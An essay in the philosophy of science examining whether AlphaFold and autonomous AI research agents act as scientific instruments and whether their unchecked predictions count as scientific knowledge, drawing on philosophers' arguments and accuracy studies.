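In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys distinguished three ways of extending human abilities. Extrapolation extends an ability that people already have, as an optical telescope extends sight. Conversion turns something suited to one sense into a form suited to another, as when sonar displays echoes on a screen. Augmentation gives people access to things for which they have no sense, such as the magnetism of an atomic nucleus. One instrument can do more than one of these. A radio telescope, for example, detects waves that people cannot sense and displays them as a picture.

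Humphreys applied the same scheme to thinking. A calculator extrapolates arithmetic, and a graph converts a table of numbers into a shape that people can take in at a glance. He was more doubtful that the mind could be augmented, but the philosopher Ramón Alvarado thinks this doubt is misplaced. In *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023), Alvarado points out that the notation of calculus and the idea of an average opened up areas of knowledge that people could not reach before, and suggests that neural networks may contain something similar.

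By this scheme, AlphaFold mostly extrapolates, because each step from sequence to structure is simple arithmetic that a person could do by hand with enough paper and time. The network might also augment biologists' thinking if its weights contain useful ways of describing proteins that biologists lack, but someone would first have to extract those descriptions. The scheme also provides no test for when to believe an instrument. Alvarado notes that even a false model can count as an extension in Humphreys's sense.

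### Hacking's needle and Hacking's grid

Hacking noticed that biologists trust their microscopes without knowing much optics. One reason he gave in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) is that they can do things to the specimen and watch what happens. For example, they push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw on a plunger big enough to hold, and see fluid ooze from the needle's tip.

The other ground is agreement between devices that work on different physical principles. Electron microscopes show small dark spots in blood platelets. These spots could have come from the beam or the preparation. Biologists mounted the platelets on a tiny metal grid with labelled squares so that they could find the same cell again under a fluorescence microscope, which uses the light from a glowing stain. The spots were in the same places. Because the two devices have hardly any physics in common,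 Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

Bas van Fraassen replied that scientists partly manufacture the agreement between instruments, because they dismiss as spurious whatever only one device shows. This objection is reasonable for methods that people have been adjusting to one another for years, but it doesn't easily explain agreement at the first attempt on a specimen that nobody had examined before.

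### What connects AlphaFold to a protein

AlphaFold's only contact with the protein it describes is through the protein's sequence. Somebody took DNA from an organism and read it with a sequencing machine, so a chain of physical causes connects the gene to the letters that enter the network, but no such chain connects the folded protein to them. Apart from artifacts caused by its own flaws, a telescope shows only objects that send it light, whereas AlphaFold will return a shape for a sequence that no organism has ever had. Protein designers use it to check whether an invented sequence is likely to fold as they intend.

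AlphaFold also has an indirect physical link to proteins through its training examples, because X-rays, electrons and magnetic fields acted on the proteins in the archive. When it predicts the structure of a new protein, it is a little like a physician who has examined thousands of patients and diagnoses a new one from a written description.

Hacking's needle test can be adapted to AlphaFold by changing a protein and checking whether the predicted shape changes as the real one does. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters tested AlphaFold on sequences with single mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt the fold. It predicted much the same folded shape as before, probably because one mutation barely changes the table of related sequences it relies on. Microscopists would worry about a microscope that still showed a cell intact after a needle had burst it.

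Developers can trace some kinds of error to a cause. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when the software finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold 3, which builds its structures by a different method, tended to produce neat structure in regions that have no fixed shape. Its developers attributed this to the new method and reduced the problem by adding an earlier version's predictions, which show such regions as loose ribbons, to the training examples. This resembles finding a fault in a type of lens. But an astronomer who doubts a single star can also swap the eyepiece, or turn the tube and see whether the star moves with it. A researcher who doubts a single AlphaFold prediction has no comparable routine, short of doing an experiment.

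The strongest argument for counting AlphaFold as an instrument is that its predictions can be checked independently. By 2020, Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had spent about ten years trying and failing to work out the structure of one microbial protein from its X-ray data. X-ray diffraction records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, the position of its peaks and troughs relative to the other beams, and the structure can't be computed without the phases. Crystallographers can borrow approximate phases from a similar shape if they have one. AlphaFold's prediction was similar enough, and the group soon solved the structure. A badly wrong shape would almost certainly have produced nonsense, so the old data, which had played no part in the prediction, confirmed it.

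Other checks show that AlphaFold's reliability has limits. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with 102 X-ray maps computed without using earlier models of the proteins. Even where predictions had very high confidence scores, their errors were about twice as large as those of good experimental structures, and roughly a tenth of these predictions were badly wrong.

### Mitchell's comparison with NMR

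Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of science, thinks scientists should judge machine learning as they judge their other instruments. In *Instrumental Perspectivism* (2019), she compares it with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, a laboratory method for finding protein shapes. The experimenter puts dissolved protein in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms, then knocks them out of line with a pulse of radio waves. As the nuclei return, they give off radio waves that vary slightly depending on the atoms nearby. The experimenter uses these signals and the protein's amino acid sequence to work out distances and angles between atoms, and then uses those to work out the protein's shape.

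Mitchell points out that nobody can compare an NMR result with the protein itself, because people can observe its atoms only through some device. Mitchell names three other reasons to trust a result: a theory of how the instrument works, the same result when others repeat the experiment, and the same result from a different kind of instrument. Scientists came to trust NMR in this way. An attempt in 1936 detected no signal, others could not reliably repeat a signal reported in 1941, and two laboratories detected one in 1946. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on dissolved proteins and X-rays on crystals could give similar shapes. Machine learning also finds things in ways unlike ours, and people can put it to the same tests. Mitchell concludes that it is a tool to use where it passes them, but does not claim that any particular system does.

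AlphaFold does well on repeatability, because another group has trained the same design from scratch and matched its accuracy. Rerunning the original network is weaker evidence, since it only repeats a calculation.

Rival networks often predict the same shapes as AlphaFold, but most of them learned from the same archive, so they may share the same errors. Experiments are a better test. AlphaFold's worst results in the 2020 contest were for proteins whose official shapes came from NMR, which left it unclear whether the network or the NMR structures were wrong. In 2022, Nicholas Fowler and Mike Williamson investigated this with a method that compares a proposed shape with NMR evidence about how rigid each part of the protein is. They found that one of the contest's NMR structures was poor. In a larger comparison, AlphaFold's shapes tended to be more accurate than the published NMR ones, though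 NMR did better on some flexible proteins. So biologists can use AlphaFold to catch errors in NMR, the method that Mitchell holds up as the example to follow.

Theory is the weakest part of the case for calling AlphaFold an instrument. The theory behind NMR concerns atomic nuclei in general and does not imply which shape a given protein has, and for Mitchell this is why NMR can be used to decide between rival proposals. Mitchell argues that which assumptions go into an instrument matters much more than how many there are. This counts against AlphaFold, which learned from answers to the same question that people now use it to answer. If structural biologists shared a mistaken habit in reading their data, the network would have learned it. Mitchell hopes that a theory of the learning rules will help, but such a theory may explain only why the error on the training examples falls, which would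 not help a biologist judge when to doubt the answer for a new protein.

Mitchell also borrows a condition from Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement. Two instruments support each other only if their results agree within their stated uncertainties and those uncertainties come from an adequate model of each instrument. AlphaFold's predictions often match experiments, but its confidence score is also a learned prediction and is not based on a model of how the network makes errors.

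### Alvarado's epistemic technology

Alvarado starts with the more basic question of what sort of thing AI is. Alvarado calls technologies that serve knowledge "epistemic technologies" and distinguishes them from others by what people design them for, what they do and how they do it. A looser definition would include too much. If anything that helped people acquire knowledge counted, Alvarado remarks, we would have to grant the coffee maker a central role in research.

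According to Alvarado, AI meets the conditions for an epistemic technology because people design it for inquiry and it works on data through operations such as prediction and analysis. Alvarado concludes that AI is primarily an epistemic technology, and more thoroughly so than others. That claim seems too strong for AI in general, since plenty of people use it to make pictures or pass the time, but it describes AlphaFold well.

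Calling a trained model an epistemic technology does not guarantee that it is reliable. A broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew, in Alvarado's example, and an epistemic technology that produces falsehoods is still epistemic. Alvarado leaves open whether AI deserves trust, and adds that good reasons to trust a method do not automatically justify trusting a technology derived from it. X-ray crystallography is reliable, for instance, but trust in a network trained on its results needs its own justification.

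Defenders of opaque medical AI often point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Alvarado answers that a patient may reasonably accept a treatment that works for unknown reasons, but a doctor who consults a radiologist wants to hear the reasons. Scientists who build on one another's results are usually in the doctor's position.

### Duede on instruments and experts

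In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models, many-layered networks such as AlphaFold. He asks where that justification comes from and rejects each of the familiar answers.

Duede objects that a trained model's past success, the obvious reason to trust it, supports new predictions only if the new cases resemble the test cases, and in many fields extreme cases are fairly common. Engineers can also train several models that do equally well on the test and then behave quite differently in use. Because the models are opaque, people can't inspect their workings to find and discard those that learned a bad rule.

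Perhaps, then, scientists trust a model as they trust an instrument. Duede divides instruments by what produces their results. In a Geiger counter, a physical process produces the reading. A particle of radiation passes through gas in an electric field and frees an electron, which frees others, producing a charge that the device can measure. Users need good reason to think that some such process links the event to the reading, but they don't need a theory of it. Alchemists used litmus to judge acidity long before anyone understood the chemistry of acids. In a computer simulation, a procedure produces the result, and users have to know which principles the procedure implements and when those principles hold.

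According to Duede, deep-learning models don't fit the description of a physical instrument or a simulation. No physical process connects the object being studied to the output, which is a mathematical function of the input. The computer only makes the calculation faster. No one can say which principles the trained function implements, either, so users can't justify it as they would a simulation.

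The remaining possibility is to trust a network as one trusts an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because a proof exists and someone competent can check it. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Some techniques estimate which parts of an input mattered most, but they show only how the output would shift if the input changed a little. Scientists don't judge a colleague's argument by estimating how the colleague would have answered a different question.

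Duede concludes that these models need a new sort of justification, and expects it to come from experiments on the models themselves.

Duede's argument against relying on past success seems the weakest part of the case. Duede allows that careful testing can establish where an instrument works before anyone has a theory of it, but doesn't extend this to AlphaFold, because mercury will always expand when heated, whereas nothing guarantees how a network will behave outside its tests. But the relation between a protein's sequence and its shape is about as lawlike as the expansion of mercury. The only doubt is whether the network follows that relation everywhere, and biologists can test this separately for proteins with many known relatives and few, or with high confidence scores and low. Proteins are also fairly well suited to such testing, because evolution has reused a limited number of folds,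 so many new proteins resemble old ones. Duede's worry is much stronger for record heatwaves, which resemble past ones less.

Mitchell and Duede would probably agree about most of what happens in a laboratory, but they disagree about whether independent checks are enough to make a tool an instrument. If they are, AlphaFold is an instrument with an unusually poor theory behind it, but it is not one if its users must also have a physical link to the object or understand the procedure. The view that independent checks are enough seems a better guide to using AlphaFold. But the lack of a physical link limits what a prediction can establish on its own, since a telescope can reveal an object that fits nothing astronomers know, while AlphaFold can only predict the probable structure of a protein with a given sequence.

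### Was Galileo's telescope opaque?

Galileo had no adequate theory of his telescope either, and the people who distrusted it for that reason were wrong about Jupiter. Duede accepts that the telescope was opaque to early astronomers, in that they could not examine the optical principles that made it reliable. They could still rely on it because light traveled from the planet through the glass to the eye.

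AlphaFold also differs from Galileo's telescope in what its users can know about it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing what a system did on a particular occasion, knowing the general rules it follows, and knowing how its parts carry out those rules. AlphaFold's users can know every multiplication it performed, but nobody can state general rules that would make sense of what it did. Galileo could not have traced a ray exactly, but he knew roughly what each part of his telescope was for. He could change a lens to get more magnification, or cover its rim to get a sharper image.

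What Galileo lacked was also short. When light passes from one transparent material into another,

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the ray and the perpendicular to the surface, and n₁ and n₂ measure how strongly each material bends light. Once people had this rule, they could work out what any lens would do. There may be no such rule for AlphaFold, if Norvig is right that some of nature's black boxes have no simple description. So the telescope was opaque only temporarily, and in a milder sense than AlphaFold.

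One of Galileo's reasons for trusting the telescope also applies to trained models. A flaw in a lens could not have produced the motions of Jupiter's moons, and a network that had learned only misleading patterns could not have predicted the shape that let Lupas interpret his X-ray data.

### Instruments that learn

In *When Measurement Instruments Learn*, Indrė Žliobaitė (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, compares ordinary measuring instruments with ones that learn. An ordinary instrument applies a fixed rule that its makers chose in advance and justified with physics, and users calibrate it against known standards. Scientists then interpret the readings, deciding what is noise, which features matter and how strongly the result supports a claim. An instrument that learns gets its rule from the training data and its makers' choices, such as which errors to penalise.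 Part of the interpretation therefore happens inside the instrument, before any scientist sees a reading.

This changes what uncertainty does. With a thermometer, uncertainty limits what people may conclude from a reading, but there is no doubt about what the reading is. With a learned instrument, Žliobaitė argues, gaps in the training data and choices in the design help to determine what comes out as a measurement in the first place. The usual safeguards still help, though less than they did:

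- Calibration holds only for the sort of data on which people calibrated.
- Two copies of nominally the same system may differ in their training data or later updates, so a failure to replicate is hard to interpret.
- Reviewers often can't see the assumptions that matter.

Žliobaitė also worries that users will replace their own judgment with a confidence score, as many researchers have done with thresholds of statistical significance. The people who build a system for reading medical images are often not clinicians, and the clinicians who use it seldom know where it fails.

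The difference between a trained model and earlier instruments is large, but it is one of degree, because instruments have long contained interpretation. NMR spectrometers average out noise and cancel unwanted signals, and cryo-electron microscopy depends heavily on image-processing software. People wrote those steps down, however, and a skeptic can change one of them and see what happens.

AlphaFold by itself is an awkward example of Žliobaitė's subject because it measures nothing, but it becomes a very good one when crystallographers use its predictions to interpret their data. The phases they take from a predicted model influence the resulting map so strongly that the map can look like the model even when the model is wrong. Crystallographers called this model bias long before AlphaFold. To counter it, they leave out part of the model, recompute the map and see whether the X-ray data restore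 the missing part. If they skip this step and deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, AlphaFold's error can end up in the training data for its successor.

### Agents that look for discoveries

The comparison with instruments is weakest for AI agents, which are models that people set a task and then leave to work through it with software tools. Galileo decided to point his telescope at Jupiter, whereas an agent can make some of those decisions itself. Krenn and Champion (2026) argue in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that the step from powerful tools to autonomous scientists is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one, because the builders would have to define concepts such as curiosity and interest precisely enough to compute them. Programmers have a crude version of curiosity, which rewards an agent for actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Interest is harder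 to define. Krenn's group has had more than a hundred leaders of Max Planck research groups rate more than four thousand AI-generated research ideas, and it still can't say what makes one interesting.

Some systems also carry out their own experiments. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning system interpreted the X-ray patterns and planned the next attempt. A group of chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then reanalyzed the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis was often poor, and many of the products were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that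 each element occupies its own positions. Scientists have long misread instruments, but here software, rather than a person, interpreted the measurements.

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, credits the discovery to Claude agents working with "only high-level direction from our scientists", though people did the laboratory work. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered some 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

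One AI agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents independently discover an unknown enzyme system"), it then compared them with known families, counted the repeating units, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and a long array of repeats of about 200 DNA letters each. In the laboratory, the company's scientists found that the array produces separate short RNA molecules when such a virus infects bacteria, but they don't know what ART does.

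Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why it might matter that an AI agent noticed an oddity in DNA. Ordinary search software sorts DNA by features that somebody listed beforehand, so it misses other kinds of oddity. Human experts do spot them but can't read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's noticing to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Researchers can't usually explain in that much detail how AlphaFold reached a given prediction.

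Many biologists were unimpressed. The enzyme was already known, and the agents found a pattern around it. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) ("AI companies that cast AI as the discoverer are out of step with how science works") quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The article also reports a broader complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope, although new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

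Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects other reactions. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that the results do not demonstrate gene editing or show the mechanism. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas called such systems good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing".

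Anthropic compares the find with CRISPR, whose history partly supports both sides. Japanese researchers came across its unusual DNA repeats in 1987. Twenty years later, biologists showed that the repeats belong to a bacterial defence against viruses, and gene editing followed in 2012. Most of the work came after the repeats were noticed, as the critics say, but that work depended on the initial discovery.

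The agents are harder to classify than AlphaFold. Duede argued that a model should not be treated as an expert because nobody can examine its reasons. These agents write down their reasons, and anyone can open the sequence and count the repeats, so how the model arrived at this claim hardly matters. Duede says that opacity does no harm where people can verify an output independently. In this respect an agent is more like a junior colleague than a telescope. But people can check only what the agents reported. The agents used their own judgment of what looked interesting to set aside all but 20 of roughly 3,500 candidates, and the biologists who read the 20 reports could not tell from them what the agents had overlooked among the rest.

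*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that an AI system should receive substantial credit for a discovery when there is evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof and produced the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. For ART, Claude's case for credit is fairly strong on the hypothesis, since the session transcripts record an agent spotting the array. But people did the laboratory work, and there is no central interpretation yet because nobody knows what ART is for.

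The last condition is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had stored drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Recul, he does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he could not show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Outsiders can't yet compare the two pieces of work. If he is right about the overlap, the discovery could be made without the agents, though they may still have made it independently.

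*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* asks researchers to keep a full record for cases like this, including the prompts, the information the system retrieved, its intermediate hypotheses and every human intervention. Such a record would show what people told the agents and what the agents looked up, but not what the model had already learned in training from decades of published work on these enzymes.

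## Whether unexplained predictions are scientific knowledge

Independent checks can show that a particular AlphaFold prediction is right, but biologists will never check most of the 241 million in the database, as Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* points out. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas, made with another tool called ESMFold2, that adds greatly to the number of unchecked predictions. Each prediction amounts to a claim that a certain protein has a certain shape. Philosophers disagree about whether these claims are scientific knowledge or only good guesses.

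### Zakharova's trilemma

The philosopher Daria Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that each look right alone but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it derives in the right way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

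Nobody knows a general principle of protein folding, so if AlphaFold's untested predictions derive from one, it must be hidden in the network's weights. But if scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, that hidden principle is not scientific knowledge, and so neither are the predictions derived from it.

The case for saying that AlphaFold produces knowledge is that scientists have good reason to trust the protein shapes in its database and build on them without testing them first. People normally count results that scientists rely on in this way as scientific knowledge.

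Zakharova supports the demand for a known theory with the example of Halley's comet. Astronomers know that it will return in 2061 because the prediction follows from a theory they know. Paracetamol looks like a counterexample, since people know that it reduces fever without knowing exactly how. Zakharova answers that they know a generalisation, and that a good success rate doesn't tell them whether the drug will work on a particular patient. Similarly, someone may know that only one lottery ticket in a million wins without knowing that their own ticket will lose. A guru's good record of naming future Nobel-winning discoveries would also not be enough for the guru to know which ones will win.

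The argument against opaque knowledge is that if a black box fell out of the sky and nobody could get at the information inside, it would seem absurd to call that information scientific knowledge. A theory that only a few experts understand is different, because other people could learn it.

The lottery example counts against only some of AlphaFold's predictions. According to a diagnosis that goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, the ticket holder lacks knowledge because they would believe the same thing, on the same evidence, if the ticket were the winner. AlphaFold usually gives a different prediction for a sequence with a different shape. But it often returns the same shape for a sequence with a mutation that destroys the fold, and in those cases it is in much the same position as the ticket holder.

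### What it costs to give up each claim

Zakharova gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, and draws on Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to a community rather than to its individual members. A result in a library textbook can be part of scientific knowledge even if nobody remembers it. Bird requires that knowledge take the form of statements, that the community have ways of filtering out false ones, and that the statements be used in decisions or further research. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold meets these conditions because its predictions are statements about protein shapes, scientists publish tests of their accuracy, and other projects use them.

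Bird thought the textbook does its job mainly because people can read it. Zakharova thinks this is so only because humans have run science so far. On this view, if a machine could write and review a paper, and others could draw further results from it, it wouldn't matter whether any human had read it. A principle of folding that nobody can read could therefore still be part of scientific knowledge.

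However, Bird's conditions fit the predictions much better than the principle behind them. Nobody has stated the principle. The published tests examine the predictions, and other researchers use the predictions. Zakharova thinks the distinction is slight, because the hidden mechanism drives research decisions through its outputs. But the chemistry of cinchona bark determined which malaria patients recovered for well over a century before chemists isolated quinine in 1820, and it would be strange to say that medicine knew that chemistry all along. The argument also depends on the network containing a principle of folding rather than a collection of useful shortcuts. Zakharova grants that this is an open question and leaves it aside.

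If AlphaFold doesn't produce knowledge, biologists are building on millions of predictions that aren't scientific knowledge, and we need another name for them. Emanuele Ratti has suggested that machine learning supplies a space of plausible hypotheses. Zakharova calls this lip service, since scientists use predicted and experimental structures in the same way. But the two aren't treated entirely alike. The Protein Data Bank doesn't accept purely computed structures, and Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, advise users to treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

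If scientific knowledge did not require a known theory, the guru's predictions would count. One could instead amend the requirement so that a prediction also counts if it comes from enough data by methods that are good at filtering out errors. This would exclude the guru's and the black box's predictions and include AlphaFold's, without claiming that science knows what is in the weights. Zakharova objects that the amendment only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, and that it leaves known predictions resting on an unknown principle.

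That combination is strange only if a theory is what makes a prediction trustworthy, and the history of astronomy suggests that a theory is not enough. One of Zakharova's examples is Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 where calculations from Newton's theory, the best of its time, had placed it. Le Verrier, who made the best-known of these calculations, later used the same theory to predict an unseen planet closer to the Sun, which would explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for that planet for decades, but it does not exist. Of the ways out of the trilemma, amending the demand for a theory seems to give up the least, but whether the predictions count as knowledge then depends entirely on AlphaFold's record.

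### How often AlphaFold is right

AlphaFold also led on the hardest proteins in the 2020 CASP contest. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares entries by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above about 0.5 usually means that the predicted and actual structures have the same overall fold. On the 23 targets for which the usual methods found no known structure to use as a template, AlphaFold averaged 0.84 and the next best method in the comparison averaged 0.61. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The typical backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

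If users are to treat a prediction as knowledge, they also need to know when to doubt it. AlphaFold's confidence score estimates a measure called lDDT, which takes pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure and checks whether the prediction puts them the same distance apart:

lDDT = 100 × (p₀.₅ + p₁ + p₂ + p₄)/4

Here p₁, for example, is the share of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 1 ångström. Across 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the confidence score and the true value. On average the two nearly matched, with a score of 90 corresponding to a true value of about 89.

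Other predictors may not have this ability. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents, which predicted structures fairly well when they could use sequence and structure databases. But they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

AlphaFold's results vary a good deal around their average, though. When Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray maps, the correlation averaged 0.56, against 0.86 for the published structures. They also measured how far each amino acid's predicted position was from its published one, and compared these distances with those between pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals.

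| AlphaFold's confidence score | Typical error (ångströms) | Share more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Yardstick: two experimental structures | 0.3 | 5% |

How much this error matters depends on how the prediction is used. An error of 1 ångström hardly affects a comparison between distant relatives, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 ångströms anyway, but it can ruin an attempt to fit a drug into a pocket. Predictions of the side chains, which do much of a protein's chemical work, were worse. About 7 per cent of the side chains in the more confident regions clearly conflicted with the X-ray data, against 2 per cent for the yardstick pairs. The amino acids that the original papers named, often because they matter to the protein's function, were predicted no better than the rest.

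The sample probably makes AlphaFold look better than it is. AlphaFold gave 86 per cent of the amino acids in these proteins a score above 90, but only 36 per cent of those in human proteins overall. Many of the low scores are for regions that have no fixed shape, so not all of them are failures.

### Where the confidence score misleads

The score concerns short distances, so it can be high for every part of a protein even if the parts are wrongly arranged. Terwilliger and colleagues found that the typical error in the distance between two amino acids grew from 0.1 ångström for close neighbours to 0.7 for pairs about 50 ångströms apart.

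In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) looked for implausible shapes that the confidence score misses. For each amino acid, they counted the others within 10 ångströms and compared the pattern around it with patterns from real structures and from known bad predictions. In 3,711 of 23,393 human predictions (15.8 per cent), at least a tenth of the amino acids had a confidence score of 70 or more but looked implausible. Most of these predictions involved long, bent helices, which AlphaFold tends to predict in regions that are really disordered. Each short stretch of such a helix looks normal, so the score stays high. The 15.8 per cent figure is rough because Sarti and Cazals trained their own score on labels they admit are inexact, and they could not measure its accuracy in the usual way.

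Some proteins take more than one shape, and a single predicted structure can't represent every shape. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a protein from the 2020 contest that moves between shapes. The laboratory's structure of this protein fitted the NMR data better than AlphaFold's prediction did. A protein's shape can also change with temperature or when another molecule binds to it, and AlphaFold 2 doesn't account for either.

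Later contests show the same division between easy and hard cases. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assessed the 2024 round in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* and found that the best predictions got the overall fold right for every single-protein target. The remaining failures were more specific. One target was a fragment of a bird virus protein, cut off partway through a region that normally forms helices. In the experimental structure, the cut end folds back and joins a sheet, but most entrants predicted a long helix, probably because their software is insensitive to such cuts. Other failures involved targets that changed shape when they bound to a partner.

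Groups of proteins that fit together, called complexes, are much harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the complexes were very difficult, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each team got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when entrants used AlphaFold 2 to generate a very large number of candidate structures.

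Entries for the 2026 round closed in September, and the organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins and in several other categories, according to 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* ("Chinese research team takes several first places in international protein structure prediction contest"). The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. The article gives rankings but not error sizes, so it doesn't show how much predictions for the difficult cases have improved.

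Given this record, it seems reasonable to count AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's overall fold as scientific knowledge when the prediction has a high confidence score, the protein has a single stable shape, and the predicted structure shows no oddity such as a long, bent helix. It doesn't seem reasonable to count its predictions of exact side-chain positions, or of most antibody complexes, as knowledge.

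### Reliability without reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed an account of this kind for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. On their view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so users have to judge its reliability in other ways. They can check that the program solves its equations correctly (verification), compare its results with measurements (validation), see whether the results survive changes to the model (robustness), and ask experts.

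Zakharova thinks this works for simulations but not for AlphaFold, because there is no theory of folding to check the program against, there are no measurements for most of the proteins it describes, and experts can't judge outputs that go beyond what anyone knows. Zakharova is right that the program can't be checked against a theory, since no equations exist that the network is supposed to solve. The argument about measurements is weaker, because people who run simulations also validate them on cases they can measure and then rely on them elsewhere. The CASP contests validate AlphaFold in the same way, using blind tests and outside judges.

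A harder problem for reliabilism is deciding which group of cases a new prediction belongs to. AlphaFold's predictions are more reliable at confidence scores above 90 than at 75, and more reliable for compact proteins than for long helices with the same score. A user who knows only the overall success rate will trust some predictions too much. Sarti and Cazals' work shows that researchers are still finding such groups five years after AlphaFold's release, and they probably haven't found them all.

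Philosophers also disagree about whether trust in people can justify relying on an opaque network. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that scientists routinely depend on colleagues' work that they can't check. On a widely held view, this is acceptable because they trust someone who understands the work and can be held to account. But nobody understands everything an opaque network has learned. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal Synthese, uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. It argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that the network is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy people who have tested it properly. So a biologist can trust the organisers of the contest that tested AlphaFold 2, who understand their own tests very well.

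Drawing on the study of scientific practice, Song argues in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge* that AlphaFold's reliability comes from how the model and its predictions have become connected to other scientific products and communities. This is close to Bird's condition that knowledge must feed into further research. But wide use can't be enough, because biologists spent about twenty years building on mesosomes, which turned out to be spurious.

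### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

Other philosophers avoid the trilemma by limiting what opaque models are used for. They rely on a distinction, usually credited to Hans Reichenbach, between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they test them. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the ring, but that did no harm because chemists judged the idea by experiments.

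Duede, who holds that opacity does no harm where people can verify an output, argued in 2023 that in many successes of deep learning, a network points researchers towards a possible connection, which they then establish by ordinary means. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, argues that scientists should use black-box systems for discovery but not for justification, because nobody can say how the system reached its answer and because judging an idea by where it came from is a well-known fallacy. The fact that a computer produced a claim should therefore count neither for nor against it.

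This reasoning works for Kekulé's dream because Mizrahi excludes dreams as unreliable, and they have no record of being right about molecules. AlphaFold does have such a record. We also trust a reading of 39 °C because of its source, a thermometer that people have tested. Mizrahi quotes the Royal Society's motto, "Take nobody's word for it." Blind contests seem consistent with that motto, since the organisers test the network as a whole instead of each prediction.

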